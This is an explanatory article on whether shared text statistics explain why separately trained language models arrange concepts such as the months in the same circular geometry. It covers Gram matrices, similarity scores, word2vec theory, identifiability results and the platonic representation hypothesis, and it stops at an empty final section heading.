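# Do the statistics of text explain why different AI models learn the same geometry?

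## What it means for two models to share a geometry

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point in space. Models built separately by different companies place some words in the same arrangement. In the best-known case, the names of the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January.

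Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the month circle in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They also found it in Meta's Llama 3 8B when they gave the model calendar problems such as "Four months from January is". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found it in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They also found it in a table of word positions, much simpler than any of these models, that they computed by counting which words appear near each other in English Wikipedia.

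"Circle" is a slightly loose word here, since the months sit at the corners of a twelve-sided figure with nothing in between, as Engels and colleagues note. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the similar ring of weekdays by moving a model's internal state around it at a steady speed. The effect on later processing changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states arranged in a ring. They did not test months.

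### Points, layers and the Gram matrix

Each layer of a network computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the list it produces for an input is the input's **representation** (or embedding) at that layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and each of its representations has 2,304 numbers. Karkada and colleagues gave it the words "The month of the year is" with each month in turn, and recorded the representation at the end of the prompt after every layer. The twelve lists from one layer form a matrix with a row for each month and a column for each of the 2,304 neurons. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define representations as this kind of matrix in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks. Each layer has its own matrix, so comparing two models always means comparing particular layers.

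Comparing two models' matrices entry by entry can miss a geometry they share. Suppose model A places the four seasons in a plane, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). Model B places winter at (0.71, 0.71), spring at (−0.71, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, −0.71) and autumn at (0.71, −0.71). Every coordinate differs, but the seasons form the same square in both models, rotated by 45 degrees in B.

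The **Gram matrix** makes the agreement visible. It lists the inner product of every pair of points, which one gets by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Up to rounding, both models give this table:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **spring** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **summer** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **autumn** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

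If X is the matrix of representations, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ. A rotation or reflection Q changes X to XQ but leaves the Gram matrix the same, because QQᵀ is the identity and so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, if two sets of points have the same Gram matrix, some rotation or reflection carries one set onto the other. The Gram matrix also determines the distances between points, since the squared distance between x and y is x·x + y·y − 2x·y. It has one row per word however many neurons a model has, so models of different widths can be compared. Researchers usually subtract the average of all the points first, so that the overall position of the points does not affect the comparison.

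The direction in which a model's square points is an accident of training. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and training starts from random weights. If those weights favour no direction, a rotated course of training is exactly as likely as the original, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier, because nobody knows which cell in one animal corresponds to which cell in another. The neuroscience review *Representational geometry* recommends the same solution, which is to build a table of pairwise differences for each brain or model and then compare the tables.

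### Principal components and linear probes

A space of 2,304 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the published circles are plots of two **principal components**. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of points varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to those before it. Stretching model A's square threefold from left to right puts winter at (3, 0) and summer at (−3, 0). The first principal component is then the horizontal direction, with 90 per cent of the variance, and the second is the vertical direction.

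Choosing what to plot takes judgement. In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the months usually form their clearest circle on the second and third components, because the first tracks the overall strength of the signal. The full figure is closer to a cone. For the Wikipedia table, Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the components, because "may" is also a verb. A plot shows only a projection of the full figure, so two models can produce the same circle even when their full Gram matrices differ.

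A **linear probe** tests whether a property can be calculated as a weighted sum of the coordinates, with the weights fitted to match the property. In the stretched square, multiplying the first coordinate by −⅓ gives 1 for summer, −1 for winter and 0 for spring and autumn, which is a crude scale of warmth. Engels and colleagues fitted two probes for month number m, one to cos(2πm/12) and the other to sin(2πm/12), so that the two outputs together give a point on a circle.

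They fitted the sums to only the first five principal components because a probe with as many free weights as examples can fit almost anything. Karkada and colleagues demonstrate this by fitting probes on 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 and testing them on the rest. Once the number of components reached 60, the error on the fitted years vanished and the error on the others rose sharply. A successful probe is evidence only if it works on examples that were not used to fit it.

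### Grades of sameness

"The same geometry" can have several meanings, and the months of the year illustrate how much these meanings differ. The months can be placed 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, starting with January on the right.

Two models' representations are **equal up to rotation and reflection** if rotating or reflecting one set makes it match the other. These operations don't change the Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of vectors. Neighbouring months, for example, have an inner product of 0.87 in both models, months a quarter of a year apart have 0, and opposite months have −1. Most comparisons also allow a difference in overall size.

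Two geometries can be **equal up to an invertible linear map**, which may stretch, squeeze or shear the points but can't collapse any dimension. If the months lie on a circle and we stretch it fivefold along the line from January to July, it becomes a long ellipse. Every linear probe still works if we divide its weight for that direction by five. But the distance between January and July grows from 2 to 10, while April and October stay 2 apart.

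Researchers disagree about whether this difference should count. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument for ignoring it, which is that the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map, so the output need not change. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should count because training is sensitive to scale. In the simplest networks, training learns the directions of largest variation first, and image networks that they trained from different random starts agreed in their largest components. They also prove that a score that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same result for any two representations once there are at least as many neurons as inputs, provided the inputs' representations are linearly independent. Twelve months in 2,304 dimensions are far past that threshold. An invertible linear map can take any twelve linearly independent points exactly onto any other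 twelve, whether or not either set looks like a circle. For a small set of words, "equal up to a linear map" is therefore informative only after a researcher has reduced the space to a few components.

**Same order of distances.** Suppose each month moves 2 units off the circle, in a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane and to every other month's direction. The distance between neighbouring months grows from 0.52 to 2.88, and the distance between opposite months from 2 to 3.46. The figure is no longer flat, and the farthest pair is only 1.2 times as far apart as the nearest, down from 3.9 times, but the ranking of the pairs by distance is unchanged.

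**Same nearest neighbours.** Two models can agree on each month's nearest neighbours and still arrange the months in different overall shapes. For example, a loop of string with twelve evenly spaced beads, one for each month, can lie as a circle, an oval or a kidney shape. As long as no two stretches of the string come close together, each bead's two nearest neighbours are the beads on either side of it.

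These definitions cannot be ranked in a single order from strongest to weakest. Equality up to rotation guarantees all the others, and the same order of distances guarantees the same neighbours. A linear map guarantees neither the same order of distances nor the same neighbours. On the stretched ellipse, the month nearest to April is October, 2 units away, while March and May are 2.5 units away. Two models can therefore be identical for every linear probe even though their months have different nearest neighbours.

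### Three scores

Real models never match exactly, so researchers measure how closely they match. **Centred kernel alignment** (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and scales the total so that identical geometries score 1. The month circle and its fivefold ellipse score 0.73. **Representational similarity analysis**, which comes from neuroscience, correlates the entries of two tables of pairwise similarities or distances. With ordinary distances and a rank correlation, the months with private directions match the plain circle perfectly.

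**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** looks only at who is close to whom. In the version of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, one finds each item's k nearest neighbours in both models, counts how many the two lists share, divides by k and averages over the items. Take the circle and the ellipse again, with k = 2:

| Month | Neighbours on the circle | Neighbours on the ellipse | Overlap |
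|---|---|---|---|
| January | December, February | December, February | 1 |
| February | January, March | January, December | ½ |
| March | February, April | November, February | ½ |
| April | March, May | October, and March or May (a tie) | ½ |

July, like January, keeps both neighbours, and each of the other ten months keeps one of two, so the average overlap is 7/12, or 0.58. Unrelated models would also score above zero, because Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n items with k neighbours each, which is 0.18 here. A dispute over what published scores show centres on how to allow for this chance agreement. None of the three scores identifies the features that two models have in common, a limit that Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based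 Representational Similarity*.

### Counting words that keep company

One proposed cause of the agreement is the training text's **co-occurrence statistics**, which record how often each pair of words appears close together. For their Wikipedia table, Karkada and colleagues counted every pair up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight, so two adjacent words counted 16 times as much as two words 16 apart.

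Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. Here are some invented ones, for an imaginary text with 500 pairs:

| | ski | beach | the | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **December** | 12 | 4 | 184 | 200 |
| **August** | 3 | 21 | 276 | 300 |
| **total** | 15 | 25 | 460 | 500 |

"December" appears with "the" far more often than with "ski", which tells us nothing about December. **Pointwise mutual information** (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would give:

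PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the share of all pairs that consist of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares of the single words. For "December" and "ski" the ratio is (12/500) / (200/500 × 15/500) = 2, so the two words occur together twice as often as they would by chance. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.69. For "December" and "beach" the logarithm is −0.92, and for "December" and "the" it is exactly 0. Singh (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing* that negative values are hard to trust for rare words. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, they would occur together by chance in one of a trillion pairs, and hardly any text is long enough to show that they do so less often.

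A table of PMI values has one row and one column per word, like a Gram matrix. If the inner products of a model's word vectors match the PMI table, the text determines the geometry of those vectors up to rotation and reflection. Karkada and colleagues derive the circular arrangement of the months from a premise of this kind.

That may or may not be why the large models agree. GPT-2, Mistral, Llama and Gemma are all transformers, the standard network design for language, and all learned to predict the next piece of text, using similar training methods and collections of writing that have much in common. Any of these similarities could have produced their agreement about the months, and we can't tell from the agreement alone which did. The Wikipedia table is more informative because it has no layers and was built without next-word prediction, though it too comes from ordinary English. A geometry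 is data-determined if it changes when the statistics of the training data change and stays the same when only the model or the training run changes. Is the circle of months data-determined, or does it come from the architecture, the training or the task?

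## The argument from shared statistics to shared shape

The case for tracing the month circle to the data has three premises:

1. A statistic of the training text fixes the learner's best solution, up to rotation.
2. Different training texts share that statistic for the concept in question.
3. Large models that read words in context inherit their geometry from such simple statistics.

If all three premises hold, separately trained models will arrange the months alike. Premise 1 is a theorem, but only for small models that learn one fixed vector per word. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about actual texts and networks. Karkada and colleagues have more evidence about networks than about texts, because they counted words only in English Wikipedia.

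### The best word vectors for a text

The theorem concerns **word2vec**, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence the word stands in. Training pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes apart the vectors of words drawn at random. Take two words i and j, and let x be the inner product of their vectors. P_ij is the share of nearby pairs in the text that consist of i and j, and P_i P_j is the share that chance would give. The pair adds this amount to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

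P_ij log(1 + e^(−x)) + P_i P_j log(1 + e^x)

The amount is smallest when x = log(P_ij / P_i P_j), the PMI of the two words, as Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014. But vectors that reproduce a whole PMI table may need as many dimensions as there are words, and word2vec has far fewer. Their result doesn't determine which approximation a model with too few dimensions will learn.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close relative of this problem. They replaced the two logarithms with approximations that hold when x is small. Apart from constants, the pair then adds

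P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of x, which they call M*:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The numerator is the actual share minus the chance share, and the denominator is the average of the two. In the invented counts for "December", M* is 0.67 for "ski", −0.86 for "beach" and 0 for "the", close to the PMI values of 0.69, −0.92 and 0. The two measures differ widely for words that rarely occur together. If two words never occur together, their PMI is minus infinity, while their M* is −2.

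Karkada and colleagues also weighted the pairs so that very common words don't dominate. The total loss is then, up to constants, ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², where each row of W is a word vector and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. WWᵀ is the Gram matrix of the word vectors. The goal of training is therefore to find word vectors whose Gram matrix is as close as possible to M*, which depends only on the text and the weighting.

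The solution uses the **eigenvectors** of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers across the vocabulary that M* merely rescales when it multiplies it, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor of rescaling. If Φ_iμ is the entry for word i in the μ-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then the best vector for word i has the coordinates

W_iμ = Φ_iμ √λ_μ

for as many of the largest eigenvalues as the model has dimensions. Each principal component of the vocabulary's vectors is thus one eigenvector of M*, stretched by the square root of its eigenvalue. Rotating all the vectors together gives another solution that is just as good, and there are no best solutions besides these rotations. Two learners with the same M* can end up with entirely different coordinates, but they have the same Gram matrix.

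A model trained from small random weights learns the components one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues derive this for random starts, though not with full rigor. Stopping training early should therefore give a coarser version of the same geometry.

The approximations make little difference. On two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, ordinary word2vec scored 68.0 per cent on a standard set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Vectors computed directly from M* scored 66.3 per cent. Vectors computed from the raw PMI table scored only 8.4 per cent, because rare pairs dominate the fit. The weighting does restrict the result, however, because no general formula gives the solution that training reaches when the weights on the pairs are arbitrary.

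### Why the months come out in a circle

The months occupy a 12-by-12 block of M*. If the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, the block has translation symmetry, and each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix **circulant**. The four seasons show what follows from this. Suppose that a text gives them these invented values:

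| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **spring** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **summer** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **autumn** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiply the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0). Winter's row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, spring's gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, summer's gives −0.8 and autumn's gives 0. The result is the same pattern times 0.8, so the pattern is an eigenvector. So is (0, 1, 0, −1), also with eigenvalue 0.8, and so is (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.4. The last eigenvector is constant, and subtracting the average of the points removes it. The embedding formula then gives:

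| | 1st component | 2nd component | 3rd component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| **spring** | 0 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| **summer** | −0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| **autumn** | 0 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

The seasons form a square when seen from above. In three dimensions, two opposite corners bend up and the other two bend down, like a saddle. Karkada and colleagues see the same saddle when they plot the months in three dimensions.

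For the months, let C(a) be the association between months a places apart, and try the wave cos(2πnj/12), where j is the number of the month and n the number of cycles per year. The row for month j gives

Σ C(a) cos(2πn(j + a)/12) = [Σ C(a) cos(2πna/12)] × cos(2πnj/12)

with both sums running over the twelve possible shifts a. To get the right-hand side, expand the cosine of the sum. The terms with sines cancel, because a shift of a months forward and a shift of a months back have the same association. The wave comes back multiplied by the number in square brackets, which is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the two waves with one cycle per year come as a pair, and plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle in calendar order. The waves with two to five cycles also come in pairs. The wave with six cycles is single and just alternates between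 +1 and −1 from month to month.

The derivation uses only the symmetry of the values C(a), so that symmetry determines which waves appear. The **kernel** C, the rule by which association falls with distance, sets the size of each wave.

In Wikipedia the association between months falls off roughly exponentially as the gap grows. For an exponential kernel that wraps round the year, the variance along each wave is proportional to

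2s / (1 + s²π²n²)

Here s is the width of the kernel, the distance over which association falls by a factor of about 2.7, with half a year as the unit. A width of 0.5 is three months. Then s²π² is 2.47, and the bottom of the fraction is 3.47 for one cycle per year, 10.87 for two and 23.2 for three. Relative to the yearly wave, the variances are 1, 0.32 and 0.15. A width of 0.2, or about five weeks, gives 1, 0.54 and 0.31. The formula is exact only for a continuous year, but Karkada and colleagues also give the version for a finite number of points, and for twelve months the numbers change slightly:

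| Cycles per year | s = 0.5, continuous | s = 0.5, twelve months | s = 0.2, continuous | s = 0.2, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| **3** | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

If one text has the wide kernel and another has the narrow one, the yearly circle in the twelve-month version accounts for 56 per cent of the variance in the first text and 39 per cent in the second, so the narrow kernel gives a figure with stronger ripples. Yet the first two components plot as a perfect circle for both texts, and the centred kernel alignment of the two full geometries is 0.96. Both geometries also rank all pairs of months by distance in the same order, because the squared distance between two months is 2(C(0) − C(a)), where a is the gap between them, and C falls steadily as the gap grows in both texts.

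### How alike two texts must be

Premise 2 can therefore be weaker than it sounds. Two texts with different tables of associations can produce the same circle, as long as both have translation symmetry and kernels that favour the yearly wave. Symmetry alone isn't enough. In a collection of half-yearly reports, January might appear mostly with July, and February with August. The wave with two cycles per year could then be the largest, and a plot of the first two components would put January on top of July.

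Karkada and colleagues offer a reason to expect the right kind of kernel in ordinary writing. They suppose that many words have a favourite time of year, as "ski" and "beach" do, and that each word becomes less likely the further the date is from its favourite time. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where t_i and t_j are the favourite times of the two words, and K depends only on the gap between them. Translation symmetry then follows from the way the seasons affect writing. An Australian newspaper would pair "ski" with July instead of December, but its months would still follow each other round the year.

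That argument is about what texts should look like, and the associations between months measured on English Wikipedia do fit the exponential kernel well, except for each month's association with itself. This exception adds nearly the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change the order of the waves. Measurements on one encyclopedia can't show how much other collections of text differ from it.

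### Enough dimensions, and no negative eigenvalues

The Gram matrix of the word vectors equals M* exactly only under two conditions.

The vectors must have at least as many dimensions as M* has non-zero eigenvalues. For the Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, that can mean thousands of dimensions. A smaller model keeps only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, so it learns the circle only if the calendar waves are among them. They are in the model with favourite times, because the yearly wave's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The circle then depends on hundreds of words besides the months, which would explain why it survived when Karkada and colleagues erased the months' associations with one another.

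To be a Gram matrix, M* must also be **positive semi-definite**, which means that none of its eigenvalues is negative. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix measure how spread out the points are along different directions, so they can't be negative. But the Wikipedia M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. If each word has one vector, training can recover only the part of M* with positive eigenvalues.

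Word2vec usually avoids this problem by giving each word two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is part of another word's surroundings. The products between the two sets can then match M*, including its negative part. But multiplying all the focus vectors by any invertible matrix A, and all the surroundings vectors by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves every product unchanged. The loss therefore fixes the geometry of the words only up to an invertible linear map, so it no longer guarantees a circle.

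Karkada and colleagues recover the stronger result by assuming that the surroundings vectors start as a rotated copy of the focus vectors. Training then keeps the two sets balanced, and the Gram matrix of the focus vectors becomes |M*|, which is M* with its negative eigenvalues made positive. The months' block of |M*| is also nearly circulant in Wikipedia, so the same waves appear. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. For word2vec with two sets of vectors, then, the geometry depends on how training starts as well as on the text and the loss.

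### From word counts to large models

A language model like Gemma computes a new representation of "May" in every sentence instead of giving the word one fixed vector. It also learns from the order of words as well as from which words occur together, so none of the theorems above applies to it directly. The main argument for premise 3 is that deep networks learn simple statistics early in training and then build on them.

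Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, using altered copies of a natural-language data set. Each copy kept the interactions between words only up to a chosen order, for instance those between pairs but not among three or more. Transformers learned the low orders first. Their error on these levelled off while they were still improving on higher orders, as one would expect if later learning adds to earlier learning without replacing it.

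*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues (2024) trained five small GPT-2 models from different random weights. In all five runs, the models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then moved closest to the probabilities of two-word sequences, and then to those of longer sequences, up to at least five words. However, two-word sequences include only adjacent words, while M* also counts words up to 16 places apart.

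Karkada and colleagues also cite Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, for the finding that models learn low-order correlations first. A third work they cite, *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, by Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), studies diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. According to the thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), diffusion models trained on artificial data from a layered grammar learned the rules of the deeper layers progressively. Models trained on web text and on photographs first produced output that was coherent only over short ranges, and those ranges grew with training. This is evidence of a general tendency in deep learning, but only indirect evidence about models that predict the next word.

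*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers theory that comes closer to premise 3. In its simplified account of next-word prediction, concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics, much as they do in word2vec.

A statistic that a network learns early need not dominate its representations at the end. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses linear probes to read several word statistics from the representations of two language models. Word frequency was the easiest to read. The PMI between a word and the one before it was much harder to read than the word's probability given the one before it, which partly reflects frequency. The method may be part of the reason, because a linear probe works on one representation at a time, while in the word2vec theory PMI is approximately the product of two words'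 vectors. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that pairwise association is the most prominent thing in a large model's representations.

The stronger objection is that context reshapes the representations. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the bare names of the months, "May" stayed out of place in the circle through all the layers, as one would expect of a word that is also a verb. When they put "The month of the year is" in front of the names, the distortion faded from layer to layer. Context brought the model closer to the ideal circle than the raw counts would, so the counts cannot be the whole explanation. Karkada and colleagues say they have no theory of this.

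Context can also shift representations away from what a model learned in training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studies directions in a model's internal space that separate true statements from false ones. During a conversation, the model could switch from representing a statement as factual to representing it as non-factual, or the reverse. These changes mostly affected what the conversation was about, while representations of generic information generally stayed stable. That fits a limited form of premise 3. The order of the months is generic information in nearly every conversation, so its geometry could well come from the training text even if the geometry of a disputed topic depends on the conversation.

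### What equal predictions guarantee

Another line of theory starts from a model's predictions, so it applies directly to transformers. If two language models give the same probability to every possible next word after every text, must they also have the same representations? Statisticians call this a question of **identifiability**.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) answered this question for the last layer in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. In that layer, a typical language model has a vector f(x) for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each possible next word y. It scores each word by the inner product f(x)·g(y), then turns these scores, called **logits**, into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

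Their proof is short. Take two next words, A and B. Both models give the same ratio of probabilities for A and B, and the logarithm of that ratio is (g(A) − g(B))·f(x). This product must therefore be the same in both models. Now choose as many pairs of words as the representation has dimensions, with difference vectors g(A) − g(B) that are linearly independent in each model. Collect the differences as the columns of a matrix L in one model and L′ in the other. Then

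L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x)

The second model's representation is the first model's multiplied by one invertible matrix. The proof requires enough different next words to span the representation space. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 possible next words.

The linear match is nontrivial because the same matrix has to work for every text. Matching only twelve months in thousands of dimensions would be trivial. But the theorem doesn't give equality up to rotation. If a model has f = (1, 0.5) and g = (0.4, 2), the logit is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. If a second model's f has a first coordinate five times as large, and its g has one a fifth as large, the logit is 5 × 0.08 + 1, again 1.4. Two models can therefore agree on every prediction while the months form a circle in one and an ellipse in the other.

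Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have a given linear property or none do. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Their proof also drops the requirement that the vectors fill the whole space.

The guarantee becomes fragile when models' predictions differ, and real models never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between two models' predictions by the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of one of them. They proved that this gap can be arbitrarily small even when no linear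 map brings the models' representations close together.

The problem is very unlikely words. After "The month after March is", suppose one model gives "sofa" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. If they otherwise agree, this adds only about six millionths to the KL divergence, so next-word training does almost nothing to correct the difference. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the logarithms of probability ratios, and here the two models' logarithms differ by 6.9.

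Nielsen and colleagues constructed an example of this. They started with a model whose representations cluster around the vectors of the possible answers, then made a second model by shuffling the answer vectors along with their clusters. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both models more confident, so the probabilities of wrong answers shrink and matter less. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Their linear similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, stayed near 0.001.

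Networks trained to classify small photographs showed something similar. The cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one training run, and between those for cars and horses in another. The runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55, so equal performance doesn't guarantee equal geometry. This is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small. The networks also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions. In further tests on artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

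The word-vector theorem is more robust in this respect, because its weighting counts errors equally for every pair of words, common or rare. If the word vectors have enough dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, the best Gram matrix is M* itself, so a small change in M* makes an equally small change in the geometry.

A stricter measure of agreement, logit distance, restores the guarantee for predictive models too. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that if two models' logits are close on average, their last-layer representations are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also implies close logits if no probability falls below some minimum, but the bound is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 possible next words, the smallest probability is at most 1 in 50,000, so the bound on the squared logit distance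 is at least 23 million times the KL divergence.

In another experiment, "student" networks learned to imitate a "teacher" on bird images. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher. But linear probes on their representations identified attributes such as crest colour with an accuracy just above the 3 per cent expected by chance. Students that matched the teacher's logits kept much more of this structure.

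Language models' representations can be more alike than the theory requires. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared the leading principal components of their representations. The last layers correlated much more strongly across the models than three earlier layers did. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they differ in width and in their predictions, so something else in the data or the training must explain the similarity. No theorem of this kind exists yet for the earlier layers, even for models with identical predictions.

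## From the statistics of text to a model of reality

The theorems so far attribute shared geometry to shared text. The present debate grew out of a bolder explanation, the **platonic representation hypothesis**, which Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows that things outside cast on the wall. In this analogy, texts and photographs are the shadows. According to the hypothesis, networks recover more of the world behind the data as they improve, so their Gram matrices should grow more alike, even when one network has seen only text and the other only images.

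### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues name three causes, one of which is the number of tasks. A model that only has to distinguish winter months from summer months can put all twelve on a line, with April and October in the same place. If it also has to distinguish spring from autumn, it needs a representation more like the circle. Every added task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that do many tasks.

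A second possible reason that large networks learn similar representations is capacity. If there is a single best representation, two small networks may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both learn it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

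All three pressures would make models learn similar things from their data, whether or not the data reflect the world accurately. The argument from capacity also requires there to be a single best representation, but next-word prediction at best determines the last layer up to an invertible linear map. Something else, perhaps the simplicity bias, would have to select among the best solutions.

### An idealised world of events

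Huh and colleagues use an idealised world to describe what the networks converge to, and offer it as one candidate among possible others. This world is a sequence of separate events drawn from an unknown probability distribution. Each kind of data records the events one-to-one, so the same event always produces the same observation and different events produce different observations. In a world of colours, for example, the event "red" always produces a red patch in the camera image and the word "red" in the text.

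A **contrastive learner** then receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from moments close together in time, and the rest combine observations drawn independently. The learner has to tell the two sorts apart, and it uses the inner product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds that a pair came from nearby moments. If a share q of the pairs did, the correct log odds for observations a and b are

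log [ q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b)) ] = PMI(a, b) + log [ q / (1 − q) ]

The last term is the same for every pair, so the best Gram matrix is the PMI table plus a constant. Word2vec solves the same kind of problem and has a similar solution.

If images and text each record the same events in the world one-to-one, they relabel the events without changing how often they occur. Suppose that red and orange each make up 20 per cent of events, and that red with orange makes up 6 per cent of nearby pairs. If the two were independent, that figure would be 4 per cent, so their PMI is log 1.5, or 0.41. A red patch then appears near an orange patch in 6 per cent of pairs in the images, and "red" appears near "orange" in 6 per cent of pairs in the text. A model trained on the images and a model trained on the text therefore learn the same table of inner products, and their vectors differ only by a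 rotation or reflection.

Such vectors exist only if the PMI table plus a constant has no negative eigenvalues. Huh and colleagues prove that this holds in a sufficiently smooth world, under conditions they call somewhat strict. No two different events may occur together more often than chance, and each event must recur near itself very often. For example, with 12 events whose PMI values with one another span a range of 0.5, each event must co-occur with itself, relative to chance, about 400 times as often as the least associated pair does. They expect weaker conditions to suffice. Real text, however, looks far from meeting the eigenvalue condition. The Wikipedia table M*, a close relative of PMI, has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and adding a constant to every entry can remove at most one of the negative ones.

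### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real colours. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and calculated the PMI of each pair of colours. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and took the representations from two versions of the language model RoBERTa. For each source, they then placed the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them fitted the data as well as possible. They compared the results with CIELAB, a colour space intended to make equal distances look like equal differences to the human eye. In the plots, all the arrangements are roughly the same.

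This tests the argument's conclusion more than the steps leading to it, since the image half used a PMI table without a learner and the language half used learners without measuring PMI. The match may also owe as much to human eyes as to light, because ordinary digital photographs store colour in three channels chosen to suit the eye, and people name colours as they see them.

### Seventy-eight vision models and a score of 0.16

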